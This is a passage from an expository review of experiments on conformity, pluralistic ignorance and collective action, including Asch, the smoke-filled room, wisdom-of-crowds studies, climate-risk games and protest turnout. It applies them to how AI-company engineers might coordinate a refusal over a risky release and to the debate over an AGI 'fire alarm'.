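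Each engineer could write down a probability and the main reasons for it, and someone could then read out all the answers at a meeting. The answers would be as public as if the engineers had spoken in turn, so this needn't make it harder for them to act together. They should keep the original answers, since whatever they say after the meeting is no longer independent.

People who answer privately can still make the same errors. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) points out that people who decide separately often rely on similar information or process it in similar ways. Ten engineers who trained at the same company and read the same test report may all miss the same flaw. To reduce these shared errors, the group would have to ask people with different information, including any doubters who had already left.

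People who expect their names to appear beside their answers may also write what they think their manager wants to read, so the first round may need to be anonymous. If all ten engineers privately think a test isn't worth running, asking them separately won't produce the evidence that could have changed their minds.

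## Laboratory experiments on conformity, judgement and cooperation

Experimenters observe how people respond to one another, which modellers have to assume. They usually put students in a room or in front of a screen, control what each one learns about the others, and record what they do. The tasks have a right answer or a cash payoff, and are much simpler than the engineers' decision.

### Asch's lines

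Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s are the best-known evidence that people will publicly agree with something they can see is false. Each subject joined a group of six to eight others and judged which of three lines matched a fourth. The others worked for Asch, and in some rounds they all gave the same wrong answer aloud before the subject spoke. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) reports that Asch's 123 subjects gave wrong answers in 36.8% of those rounds. People who judged the lines alone almost never made a mistake. Subjects varied widely, and about a quarter never went along with the group.

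In another version, Asch gave the subject an ally, a confederate who answered correctly. Subjects then made only about a quarter as many errors as they did against a unanimous group. Most subjects also said what they saw when the one dissenting confederate chose a worse line than the majority did. But when an ally who had been answering correctly joined the majority partway through, subjects began conforming again.

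These results suggest that the first engineer to voice a doubt could make it much easier for a second to do so, even if most people in the room still seem calm. However, Asch's subjects could see the right answer, and they risked only some embarrassment by speaking up.

Franzen and Mader repeated Asch's experiment at the University of Bern in 2021 with 210 people, mostly students, and analysed the results of 202. Each subject sat with five confederates, who gave wrong answers in six of the ten rounds. Subjects who were not paid extra for correct answers followed the group in 33% of those six rounds. This is close to Asch's figure and somewhat above the 25% average in an earlier meta-analysis of 44 close replications. The rate varied from 10% to 47% between rounds, so a single figure for how much people conform can be misleading.

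### Does paying people help?

Asch did not reward his subjects for correct answers. Franzen and Mader therefore paid half of their subjects one Swiss franc for each correct answer, on top of the 20 francs that everyone received. The subjects offered this bonus followed the group 25% of the time, compared with 33% for the others. A franc is a small reward, so a larger one might have reduced conformity further.

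Other experiments suggest that payment can also increase conformity. In a 1996 study that Franzen and Mader describe, 90 people did eyewitness tasks alongside two confederates who gave wrong answers. The chance to win $20 for accuracy roughly halved conformity, to 15%, when the task was easy, but increased it when the task was hard. In a 2020 online experiment with 391 people, larger rewards for correct answers to trivia questions made people more likely to choose the most popular answer, which they could see. *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* (2019) also found more conformity when people earned money for their own accuracy than when they shared a reward for the group's accuracy.

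The distinction between normative and informational conformity helps to explain this. People who want the prize should trust their own eyes on an easy question, even if disagreeing is awkward. When the question is hard, wanting to be right is a reason to follow the others, because they may know something you don't. Judging the danger of an AI system is hard, so engineers who care a great deal about getting it right may be more inclined to follow their colleagues than engineers who don't.

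### Political opinions

Franzen and Mader also asked their subjects five political questions, again after confederates had answered aloud. The confederates all said yes to a given question in some groups and all said no in others.

| Question | Subjects who said yes after the group said yes | Subjects who said yes after the group said no |
|---|---|---|
| More power for the federal government? | 27% | 3% |
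| More power for trade unions? | 72% | 29% |
| More power for the employers' association? | 44% | 6% |
| More liberties for citizens? | 81% | 33% |
| More freedom for companies? | 46% | 8% |

The average gap is 38 percentage points, so the answers of nearly two in five subjects seem to have depended on what the group said, although some of them would have agreed with their particular group anyway. Subjects may rarely have thought about such general questions before, and people with firm views might be harder to sway. Because subjects answered only once, aloud, it isn't clear how many changed their minds and how many only changed what they said.

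In Mallinson and Hatemi's *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change* (2018), 58 people gave their views on a local political issue. Of those who then joined a group discussion of 30 to 45 minutes, 38% changed their opinion, compared with 8% of those who only read information that contradicted their view. But people in a discussion may hear good arguments as well as feel pressure, so the difference doesn't measure conformity alone.

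Researchers often compare subjects who answer aloud with subjects who hear the same group but answer privately, to separate public compliance from real persuasion. Deutsch and Gerard found that anonymity reduced conformity without eliminating it, which suggests that both compliance and persuasion contributed. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* criticises the usual comparison for using different people in each condition. Asking one person to answer privately while everyone else speaks aloud may also affect the answer.

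It is also unclear whether people conform more among friends and allies. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* lists a 2019 replication from Bosnia and Herzegovina in which 59% of subjects conformed at least once, and subjects conformed more when the majority belonged to their own group. That would make dissent harder among like-minded people. But Franzen and Mader, whose subjects did not know the confederates, suggest that friends might tolerate dissent better than strangers would.

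### The smoke-filled room

In 1968, Bibb Latané and John Darley studied how people react to a possible danger by sending smoke through a vent into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the 24 students who were alone, 18 reported the smoke. Another ten each sat with two confederates who ignored it, and only one of the ten reported it. They also ran eight groups of three real subjects, and someone reported the smoke in only three of those groups.

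Someone reported the smoke in 38% of those three-person groups. If each member had been as likely to report it as people who were alone, the figure would have been about 98% (1 − 0.25³). With only 58 subjects, the exact rates are uncertain, but chance is very unlikely to explain such a large gap.

The reasons people stayed put are less clear. Katja Grace (2021), a researcher at the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, quotes Latané and Darley's account of what their subjects said afterwards. Those who hadn't reported the smoke said they had decided it wasn't a fire. Many thought it was steam or air-conditioning vapour, and two suggested it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Almost all claimed to have paid little attention to the other people in the room. They may have been hiding their embarrassment, perhaps even from themselves, or the others' calm may have convinced them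 that nothing was wrong.

### Does AI need a fire alarm?

Yudkowsky, in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), uses this experiment to argue against waiting for a clear sign before working on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. He points out that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door. He can't remember an alarm that signalled a real fire, yet people leave the building when they hear one. He concludes that an alarm works by creating common knowledge that it is socially acceptable to react. In his view, people who see smoke and hesitate are worried about looking foolish, though they think they are unsure about the fire.

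Yudkowsky thinks there will be no such alarm for AGI. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes his conclusion that people can act anyway, or not act "until it's too late to help much, in the best case". He compares the situation to learning that aliens will land in thirty years. He argues that anyone who proposed doing nothing yet should at least have a schedule of what to start and when, and that someone without one is probably procrastinating.

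Grace agrees that embarrassment makes people less cautious, but doubts that fire alarms fix this. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed in their seats even though an alarm was ringing. Grace also mentions a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store that killed ten people, all in its restaurant. Some customers there reportedly wouldn't leave before paying or finishing their meals, but Grace isn't sure how well the evidence supports this as an explanation for the deaths.

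Grace thinks alarms work for several more ordinary reasons. They wake people up, they are unbearably loud, and institutions such as universities order everyone out when an alarm rings. They also give nervous people a reason to leave that doesn't depend on their own judgement. Grace thinks evidence about AI can gradually provide the same kind of justification. Someone who would feel silly saying "AI seems scary" can cite a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of an outcome about as bad as the destruction of the world. A famous scientist's warning might help more than a new technical achievement, because someone else has then taken responsibility for calling the situation dangerous.

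Grace expects concern to grow through conversation. One person casually asks whether anyone can smell something, another says it might be smoke, and a third gets up to look. Each remark makes the next slightly less awkward. One of Grace's historical examples is recombinant DNA, where a few scientists worried about some experiments and faced opposition from others before the Asilomar conference on the subject. Grace's practical advice therefore differs from Yudkowsky's. Someone who thinks it is too early to act on AGI should keep following the evidence and correct for the tendency to seem relaxed, but shouldn't start acting just because no alarm will come.

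Grace also questions whether the groups in the experiment were irrational. Two other people who see smoke and stay calm are some evidence that it is harmless, and there was no fire. Grace suspects that people are reluctant to stand out in general, not only to show fear, and finds it just as hard to wear a cape in public or be the first to dance. Embarrassment doesn't easily explain an earlier study by Darley and Latané, in which people reacted less to an emergency when others were aware of it, even though the others couldn't see their reactions.

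Grace is probably right that people don't need an alarm that everyone hears. In Asch's experiment, most subjects stopped going along with the majority when they had just one ally, even though the majority still disagreed with them. But the smoke experiment is a problem for Grace's more hopeful account, because in five of the eight groups nobody reported the smoke. Those subjects were strangers with a questionnaire to finish, while Grace's examples mostly involve friends and colleagues, who may find it easier to raise concerns. The experiment would have been more informative about public agreement if it had included a confederate who said, "I think that's smoke."

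### When seeing other people's guesses doesn't help

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested whether a group's judgement improves when its members share their opinions, which neither Asch nor Latané and Darley had measured. They had 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12, answer six factual questions about Switzerland, such as how many murders it registered in 2006. The students guessed five times for each question and earned up to 1.40 francs per guess, depending on how close it was. Between guesses, they saw everyone's answers on two of the questions, the group's average on two others, and nothing on the remaining two.

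A few students guessed far too high, which distorted the ordinary average. Switzerland's population density was 184 people per square kilometre, but the average first guess was 2,644. Lorenz and colleagues therefore used the geometric mean, which gives much less weight to very large numbers. The geometric mean of these guesses was 132.

When students could see what others had guessed, their answers moved closer together, but the group's geometric mean didn't become significantly more accurate. As the range of guesses narrowed, the true answer tended to end up nearer its edge or outside it. Students still became more confident than they did when they couldn't see others' guesses. A government that consulted such a group could easily take their close, confident agreement as a sign that they were right.

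The result is less damaging to the students themselves. If errors are squared, they obey an exact rule:

error of the average = average error of the individuals − diversity

Diversity here is the average squared distance between each guess and the group's average. Suppose the right answer is 100, and Ana guesses 80 while Ben guesses 140, for an average of 110. After hearing each other, they change their guesses to 105 and 115.

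| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Average guess** | 110 | 110 |
| **Average squared error of Ana and Ben** | 1,000 | 125 |
| **Diversity** | 900 | 25 |
| **Squared error of their average** | 100 | 100 |

Both guesses are now much closer to the truth, and their average is no worse, but both are too high, whereas before one was too high and the other too low. If diversity falls and the group's error stays the same, the individuals must have become more accurate on average. Becker (2018), in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, notes that a reanalysis of the Zurich data found this.

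### When it does help

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, ran a larger online experiment with 1,360 people. Participants estimated quantities such as the calories in a meal, the number of sweets in a jar or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats, and earned more for closer answers. Each person guessed once alone and then revised their guess twice.

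Of these people, 520 were in 13 networks of 40 where everyone had equal influence, and each person saw the average guess of four others. As in Zurich, their guesses became less spread out, here by 43%. But the average individual error fell by 23%, and the error of the group's average fell by 10%. The group's average became more accurate in 12 of the 13 networks. In control groups, where people revised their guesses without seeing anyone else's, the average didn't improve significantly.

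People who started with better guesses changed them less, on average. Becker and colleagues still found this pattern after allowing for the fact that people with bad guesses usually had further to move. It can improve a group's average guess without anyone knowing who is right. If Ana is nearly right and keeps her guess, while Ben is far off and moves towards hers, their average improves.

Another 13 networks each had one central person, chosen at random. Everyone else saw only that person's guess, while the central person saw the average of the others' guesses. When the central person's guess was on the same side of the group's average as the truth, the average error fell from 0.56 to 0.32 standard deviations. When it was on the other side, the error rose from 0.84 to 1.01. There was no easy way to choose a better central person, because Becker and colleagues found that accuracy on one question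 hardly predicted accuracy on another.

A campaign built around one famous scientist looks somewhat like the second kind of network. A scientist who has studied the subject may be a better guide than a randomly chosen stranger, but if the scientist is wrong, the followers probably will be too.

### Why the two experiments differ

The results conflict less than the titles suggest. Lorenz and colleagues also found that the group's error fell slightly, especially when students saw the average, but their statistical tests only partly supported this. Becker argues that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect an improvement reliably. Becker and colleagues also used a different measure, the ordinary average, which would have represented the Zurich students' guesses poorly.

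In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people in total, including the two above. Groups did better with unequal influence among members when a few first guesses were wildly high, and with equal influence when the guesses were spread more evenly.

Suppose nine people guess 100, one guesses 10,000, and the truth is about 100. The average is 1,090, because the one wild guess counts as much as any other. If one randomly chosen person has most of the influence instead, there is a nine in ten chance that this person guessed 100. Almaatouq and colleagues conclude that no single pattern of influence is best for every question.

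Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021), in *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence*, found similar gains in accuracy whether people saw all the guesses or only their average, so the form in which people see the guesses may matter less.

Sharing answers is most likely to mislead when the people who feel sure are wrong. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* distinguishes difficult questions from tricky ones, which people tend to answer confidently but incorrectly. It found that a group's final accuracy depended strongly on how tricky the question was, and that most of the learning came from people who admitted they were undecided. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* (2015) warns that a crowd with a shared bias can come to agree on a value far from the truth.

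Nobody knows whether the danger of advanced AI is a tricky question in this sense. A round of sharing estimates should help the group if the engineers least willing to change theirs are also the best informed, but it could make the group less accurate if those engineers are simply the most committed to a view.

The people in Zurich and in the online networks also guessed privately before they saw anything, unlike the later speakers in a cascade.

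### Talking before acting

In 2014, Kyle Thomas, Peter DeScioli, Omar Haque and Steven Pinker tested whether people treat common knowledge differently from knowledge that they merely share. In a stag hunt game, participants played merchants who could work alone for a guaranteed profit or try for a larger one with a partner. Some heard privately about the opportunity to work together, some were also told that their partner knew about it, and others learned of it from a loudspeaker announcement to both partners.

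More people tried to work together after the loudspeaker announcement than after either kind of message. The researchers concluded that people treat common knowledge as a distinct category. The result is better evidence for the theory than Chwe's historical examples, because the researchers changed only how the news arrived. But the stakes were small, and the scenario spelled out what each person knew, whereas real colleagues usually have to guess what others know.

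Talking also helps in free-rider problems, where selfish players would be expected to ignore it. David Sally's 1995 meta-analysis of experiments from 1958 to 1992 found that discussion raised cooperation by roughly 40 percentage points. Daniel Balliet's 2010 meta-analysis also found a large effect, about one standard deviation on average. The effect was more than twice as large for face-to-face talk as for written messages.

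These gains are much larger than the 18 points that Duffy and Feltovich found when one player could send a single message in a prisoner's dilemma. In a conversation, people not only learn that others agree but can also make promises, explain the problem to each other and start to feel like a group. A meeting of ten engineers could therefore increase cooperation much more than an open letter signed by the same ten people.

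People can also show that they mean to cooperate by paying beforehand to make a joint task more valuable. In Gill, Prowse and Reddinger's *Dynamic investment and coordination in teams* (2025), more than 600 people played a repeated stag hunt in pairs. At the start of each round, both players could pay to raise the value of the joint task for the rest of the game, and then each chose between that task and a safe one they could do alone.

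The payment was wasted if the pair never worked together, so it could work as a costly signal, and Gill and colleagues found evidence that it did. But players invested less than would have been best for the pair, and only 43% of pairs achieved the best possible result. Players invested more when each payment added more to the joint task. An engineer who spends several weekends drafting a plan for a joint refusal may convince colleagues in a similar way, since the plan would be useless without them.

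### Games about catastrophe

Manfred Milinski and colleagues designed a game in 2008 to represent dangerous climate change. In each group, six students had €40 each and could give up to €4 in each of ten rounds. If the group gave at least €120 in total, or €20 each if split equally, everyone kept what they had left. If not, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing all of it, depending on the group.

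| Risk of losing everything if the group misses the target | Average kept if nobody gives | Kept if everyone gives €20 | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | None of 10 |

Giving nothing made financial sense when the risk was 10%, so the groups facing that risk weren't failing to coordinate. With a risk of 90%, everyone would have been far better off if their group had reached the target, yet half the groups missed it. The players could see one another's contributions but couldn't discuss them. Believing in a serious danger seems not to have been enough to make people act together.

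Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues added pledges to a similar game in 2011, with the risk set at 50%. Twice during the game, players in some groups could make non-binding announcements of how much they intended to give. When players started with equal amounts, seven of ten groups reached the target with pledges and five of ten without. When half of the players started richer than the rest, six of ten groups reached it with pledges and two of ten without. With only ten groups of each kind, the size of these gains is uncertain, but pledges seem to have helped most when players had to work out who should pay more.

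In a 2012 experiment by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, groups of ten could propose a target and make pledges before contributing to prevent a shared catastrophe. Groups that knew exactly how much they had to contribute nearly always prevented it, and uncertainty about how bad it would be made little difference. Pledges helped much less when players knew only that the required amount lay within a wide range. Cooperation then collapsed, even though players could still agree on a goal.

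Suppose a catastrophe would cost each person €15, each unit of effort costs €1, and the group needs exactly 150 units to prevent it. If the total is 150, anyone who withholds a unit saves €1 but loses €15. Now suppose the danger point is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200. Withholding a unit still saves €1, but it raises the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point, which costs that person 15 cents on average. The uncertainty therefore turns a coordination problem back into a free-rider problem. In a later study, Barrett and Dannenberg found that groups often succeeded again when the range of possible danger points was narrow enough.

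People who agree that some future AI system would be catastrophic still don't know which one, and this is a serious obstacle to turning their agreement into joint restraint. Each company can tell itself that one more step probably won't matter. The companies could agree to stop at a definite point, such as a particular test result, but the danger wouldn't necessarily begin there. A company that went slightly past that point would probably face no consequences unless the others were watching and ready to respond.

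The comparison has limits, because the players risked only a few euros and a company that builds a dangerous system also takes most of the profit. When a refusal needs a known number of people to succeed, the group's task is closer to the version of the experiment with a known danger point. The engineers, for example, know roughly how many of them the company can't replace, even if they don't know how dangerous the system is.

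### Cheap support and later help

Some critics of online campaigns worry that people who click or sign will feel they have done their part. Kirk Kristofferson, Katherine White and John Peloza tested this in 2014 by comparing public and private token support. In one experiment, people on a university campus received a free poppy for Remembrance Day. Some wore it in public, and others took it away in an envelope. Someone then asked them to donate to the cause.

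People who had accepted the poppy privately gave more than those who wore it, who gave about as much as people who hadn't been offered one. Kristofferson and colleagues' explanation is that wearing a poppy satisfies a wish to look good to others, which leaves less reason to give. They argue that taking one privately reminds people that they care about the cause, and they then want to act consistently with that.

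The difference depended on how people related to the cause. Prompting public supporters to think about how the cause's values matched their own made them more helpful. Like-minded people who already care about AI risk might therefore be less likely than passers-by to stop at a token gesture.

In Yu-Hao Lee and Gary Hsieh's 2013 experiment, people who signed an online petition were more likely to donate to a related charity afterwards than those who didn't sign. Participants chose whether to sign, so the signers may have cared more about the cause to begin with.

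Both experiments asked people to donate, which they can leave to others, so neither shows what happens when colleagues also learn from a public gesture that joint action could work. Signing a letter that the manager will read is also riskier than wearing a free poppy, and organisers can ask people to agree to the next step when they sign.

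## Surveys and field experiments on learning what others think

Outside the laboratory, people already have some idea of what those around them think. Researchers look for pluralistic ignorance by asking each person for their own view and for a guess at how many others share it. Some then tell a randomly chosen part of the group the true figure and compare what those people do next with what the rest do.

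### Drinking at Princeton

Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller published a well-known series of such studies in 1993, using students at Princeton University. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) describe three of them in *HumanStudy-Bench*, where they rebuilt the studies to test whether AI models would answer as the students had. In one, 132 students rated their own comfort with campus drinking on an 11-point scale, then estimated the average student's comfort. Their own ratings averaged about 5.3, while their estimates for the average student averaged about 7. If they had judged one another correctly, the two figures would have matched. Some students may have understated their own comfort to look responsible, which would make the real gap smaller.

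Schroeder and Prentice (1998), in *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students*, report that students in the earlier research also thought their friends were more comfortable with drinking than they were. Male students' attitudes moved over time towards the norm they had wrongly perceived, so their belief about it became partly true.

Schroeder and Prentice then tested a correction on first-year students in their first week of classes. All the groups watched the same short video. Some discussed how students misjudge each other's comfort with drinking, while others discussed how to make responsible decisions about alcohol. Four to six months later, the students who had discussed the misperception reported an average of 3.10 drinks a week, compared with 5.05 for the others.

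However, the discussion doesn't seem to have worked by correcting students' estimates of their peers. The gap between students' own comfort with drinking and their guess about the average student's shrank from 0.78 points to 0.25, but by about the same amount in both conditions. Schroeder and Prentice suggest that the students who had discussed the misperception still thought drinking was normal but felt less pressure to join in, because they knew that not everyone supported it. This fits Asch's finding that a single ally greatly reduces conformity. The evidence for the effect is fairly weak, though. Only 143 of the 452 students completed the follow-up, they reported their own drinking, and the difference was only just statistically significant.

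### Support for climate policy

In *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) asked 6,119 American adults to guess what share of the country worried about climate change and what share supported various policies. They compared these guesses with national polls from the same year.

| Opinion | Share of Americans in polls | Average guess |
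|---|---|---|
| At least somewhat worried about climate change | 66% | 43% |
| Support a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, with other taxes cut | 67% | 37% |
| Support wind and solar power on public land | 80% | 43% |
| Support a Green New Deal | 66% | 38% |

Between 79% and 88% of people underestimated support, depending on the question. Republicans' guesses were 5 to 12 points lower than Democrats', but Democrats guessed too low as well. Education made almost no difference. People with doctorates were off by 27 points on average, and people who hadn't finished high school by 28.

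Visible protest was only weakly related to accuracy. Residents of the states with the most environmental protests per person were off by about 26 points, compared with about 28 in the states with the fewest. Sparkman and colleagues can't tell whether the protests caused even this small difference.

The Global Climate Change Survey found a similar gap around the world. Interviewers asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, and to guess how many out of 100 other people in their country would. 69% said they would, but the average guess was 43%. Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, put the gap at 28.7 percentage points when every country counts equally.

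### How the questions can exaggerate the gap

These surveys compare what people say about themselves with what they guess about others, and people may overstate their own generosity. The University of Bath's *1% Giving* (2024), a blog post, suggests that this might explain part of the global gap between the two. If only 50% of people would really give 1% of their monthly income, for example, the gap would be 7 points instead of 26. The answers do have some connection to behavior, since Americans who said they would give donated 43% more to a climate charity in a separate test. But a larger one-off donation doesn't show that someone would give up 1% of their income every month.

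Sparkman and colleagues described the policies in the same words as the polls. They argue that if a flattering description raised support in the polls, it should also have raised people's guesses about that support. This addresses the wording, but not the people who tell a pollster they support a policy they hardly care about. Someone guessing how many Americans support a carbon tax may be thinking only of those who actually want one.

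Guesswork also tends to produce a gap. When the true figure is 69%, a guess can be 69 points too low but only 31 points too high. Completely random guesses would average 50%, 19 points below the truth. Geiger, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, note that people generally underestimate large shares and overestimate small ones. In the American survey, many guesses clustered around 50% and 25%, which are easy numbers to pick when you don't know.

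But guesswork can't explain the whole gap, since the average guesses in both surveys were well below 50%. In 11 countries in the global survey, no more than half of people said they would give. If guesses were wrong only because unsure people guessed closer to 50%, they would have been too high in most of these countries, yet the average guess was too low in all 125. So people are probably too pessimistic about others, though less than the headline figures suggest.

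The global survey also found that people who thought more of the public would give were more willing to give too. Each extra percentage point in someone's guess went with a 0.46-point increase in their own chance of saying yes. If the guess caused the willingness, closing the 26-point gap would raise the share of people willing to give by about 12 percentage points. But people also tend to assume that others are like them, so the willingness may have caused the guess, and researchers have to change people's guesses to find out.

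### Saudi husbands

Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott ran an experiment in Riyadh on learning what others think, published in 2020. By custom, Saudi husbands had a large say in whether their wives worked. The researchers recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 and brought them together in groups of about 30 from the same part of the city, so many of the men knew each other.

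Each man answered privately whether women should be allowed to work outside the home, and guessed how many others in the room would say yes. The most accurate guessers earned a reward. About 87% of the men said yes, but the average guess was 63%, and roughly three-quarters of the men guessed too low. The researchers also used a method that hid each man's answer even from the researchers. Men saw a list of statements and reported only how many they agreed with, and some lists included the statement about women's work. The difference between the average counts for lists with and without that statement put support at about 80%, so most of the men weren't just saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

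The researchers then told half of the men the true figure for their group. Finally, every man chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matched women with jobs. The service was the choice of 32% of the men who had learned the figure, compared with 23% of those who had not. The increase came mainly from men who had guessed too low.

Three to five months later, the researchers reached about three-quarters of the men by phone.

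| What the husband reported about his wife | Husband not told the figure | Husband told the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Had applied for a job outside the home | 6% | 16% |
| Had been to an interview for one | 1% | 6% |
| Was working outside the home | 7% | 9% |

The difference in employment was too small to distinguish from chance. Still, learning a single number apparently changed what some families did months later, and most attempts to correct beliefs have achieved less.

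The men learned the figure individually, and they didn't need common knowledge to act on it because each could sign his wife up without waiting for anyone else. Some had probably held back because they feared their neighbours would disapprove. Similarly, a private survey result might be enough to embolden an engineer who keeps quiet at lunch for fear of looking foolish, but it wouldn't be enough for one who will refuse to work on the release only if five others do.

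### Corrections about climate change

Telling people how many others care about the climate has had weaker and less consistent effects. *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change*, an American experiment published in 2024, had one of the more encouraging results. Participants divided $450 between themselves and a climate charity, and those told how many Americans try to fight global warming, or think people should, gave somewhat more. The effect was strongest among people who doubted that climate change was a threat.

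Geiger and colleagues surveyed 3,653 people in 11 countries. In every country, people underestimated how many of their fellow citizens believed that humans were causing climate change, by between 7.5 percentage points in Indonesia and 20.8 in Brazil. The researchers then showed some of those who held this belief themselves the real figure for their country. The correction largely failed to make these people more willing to change how they lived, raise the priority they gave government action, or improve their opinion of what their country's citizens could achieve together. At most, it made them very slightly more willing to say what they thought about climate change, and that effect was too small to distinguish confidently from zero.

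Geiger and colleagues point out that many earlier experiments used invented figures, which may have overstated public agreement. These experiments can still show how people respond to news of a consensus, but the response may be larger than any true figure would produce.

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024) compared 11 ways of encouraging climate action among about 59,000 participants in 63 countries. One asked participants to guess what share of people in their country considered climate change a global emergency, then told them the actual figure, which was 65% in the United States. Participants could then do a tedious on-screen task to have real trees planted. None of the 11 methods got people to do more of the task, and several made them do less. *Conformity to social norm interventions is not amplified in tighter nations* (2026) tested a similar correction and two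 other messages about what most people do or think. These messages did not work better in countries with stricter social norms, where one might expect people to follow the majority more closely.

Powdthavee and Geiger call the evidence on such corrections mixed and say they tend to work best where the gap is large. This may partly explain the difference from Riyadh, where the gap was about 24 points. The Saudi men also learned about people they might meet again, and faced a decision that those people could judge. Brazilians who hear that belief in human-caused climate change is more common in their country than they expected learn little about what their neighbours would think of a smaller car.

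It is also hard to say how long the effects last. The climate experiments in many countries measured people's reactions in the same online session in which they saw the message. Unusually, researchers in the Riyadh and Princeton experiments checked for effects months later, and the Princeton participants had discussed the matter in a group.

### Hong Kong students who stayed at home

In the experiments so far, learning that others agree either helped or did little. Davide Cantoni, David Yang, Noam Yuchtman and Jane Zhang found the opposite in a study of protest published in 2019. Every year on 1 July, people in Hong Kong marched for democracy. About a week before the 2016 march, the researchers asked more than 1,200 students at one university whether they planned to go, and paid them for accurate guesses of how many other students in the study planned to.

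The day before the march, the researchers told a random subset of the students that 17% of the participants planned to go. They asked again what turnout the students expected, and after the march, they asked who had gone.

After the message, students who had guessed too low expected more people to march and became less likely to go themselves, while those who had guessed too high expected fewer people and became more likely to go. This effect is hard to attribute to simply receiving a message, because a message that merely reminded students of the march, or annoyed them, should have moved both groups in the same direction.

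The result contradicts the threshold models' assumption that people are always more willing to join when more others do. It also means that correcting pluralistic ignorance can reduce turnout. If students who favour democracy learn that more of their classmates will march than they thought, some may decide that they aren't needed.

The march, however, was a legal, regular and mostly peaceful event that drew tens of thousands of people, so a student risked little by going in a small group and had little effect on the size of the crowd. Safety in numbers would matter much more to someone deciding whether to join a banned demonstration. The students also learned about people at their university in general rather than about their friends.

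In a later experiment in the same city, published in 2021, Bursztyn and the four Hong Kong researchers paid some students to attend the 2017 march and count the crowd. Those students were also more likely to go the following year, when nobody paid them, but only if enough of the people they studied with had been paid to go in 2017 too. The researchers think going together created friendships that kept people involved, which simply hearing about strangers' plans would be unlikely to do.

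### Climate marches and canvassing

Johannes Jarke-Neuert, Grischa Perino and Henrike Schwickert ran a similar experiment with 1,510 adults in Germany's four largest cities, two weeks before a climate protest. They varied what people heard about others' plans and later asked who had gone. They estimated that expecting 30% turnout among the other participants, instead of 20%, made a person about 6.7 percentage points less likely to go. The exact figure depends on a statistical model, but the direction matches the Hong Kong result. The study is especially relevant to public agreement about AI because the participants were like-minded people worried about a shared danger.

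Anselm Hager, Lukas Hensel, Johannes Hermle and Christopher Roth found the same effect among people who had already volunteered. During a national election campaign, they told some of a European party's canvassers how much their fellow activists planned to canvass. Those who learned that others planned to do more than they had expected then canvassed less, according to data from the party's canvassing app. The drop was larger for canvassers with weaker social ties to the party.

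Social ties may also explain why Felipe González found a very different pattern in Chile's 2011 student movement. Students became more likely to skip school on protest days only once more than about half of the people in their network were skipping. This looks like a participation threshold, but the study was observational, and a student has other reasons to stay away when most of the class is missing.

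### When other people replace you

Ana's choice shows how both results can be right. Suppose the company must delay the release if at least six of the ten engineers refuse to work on it. If Ana cares only about the outcome, her refusal matters only when exactly five of the other nine refuse. The table shows how likely that is if each of the nine decides independently.

| Chance that each colleague refuses | Chance that Ana's refusal decides the outcome | Chance that the refusal fails even if Ana joins |
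|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 98% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 80% | 7% | 2% |
| 90% | 1% | 0.1% |

If Ana thought each colleague had a 20% chance of refusing and learns that it is 50%, she has much more reason to join. If she then learns that it is 90%, joining is very safe, but she will almost certainly get the delay even if she doesn't take part. If refusing would lose her a bonus or a manager's goodwill, she may leave it to the others. The engineers therefore have a coordination problem when support is low and something close to a free-rider problem when it is high.

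Nothing similar happened in Riyadh, because a husband couldn't rely on other men's decisions to get his wife a job. Replacement is a danger when everyone benefits from the result, extra people add little to it, and taking part is burdensome even if the effort succeeds. It is less of a danger when taking part is rewarding in itself, for example because friends are going or staying away would be embarrassing.

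An organiser could adapt to this by saying how many people are still needed as well as how many have joined. "We have four and need six" gives Ana a reason to act, while "nearly everyone is with us" may not. A letter or march without a fixed target is harder to judge because nobody knows how many people are enough.

### When neighbours can see who voted

Voting is close to a pure free-rider problem, because one vote almost never decides an election. In the United States, the public can look up who voted, though not how they voted. In an experiment with 180,000 Michigan households before the August 2006 primary, Alan Gerber, Donald Green and Christopher Larimer tested whether this visibility could increase turnout. They sent some households one of four letters and sent the rest nothing.

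| What the letter said | Turnout |
|---|---|
| No letter | 29.7% |
| Voting is a civic duty | 31.5% |
| Researchers are studying whether you vote | 32.2% |
| Here is your household's voting record | 34.5% |
| Here are your household's and your neighbours' records | 37.8% |

The last two letters also promised an updated record after the election, so the letter about neighbours told people that their neighbours would soon know whether they had voted. It raised turnout by 8.1 percentage points, more than four times as much as the appeal to civic duty. The experiment included too many households for chance to explain the difference.

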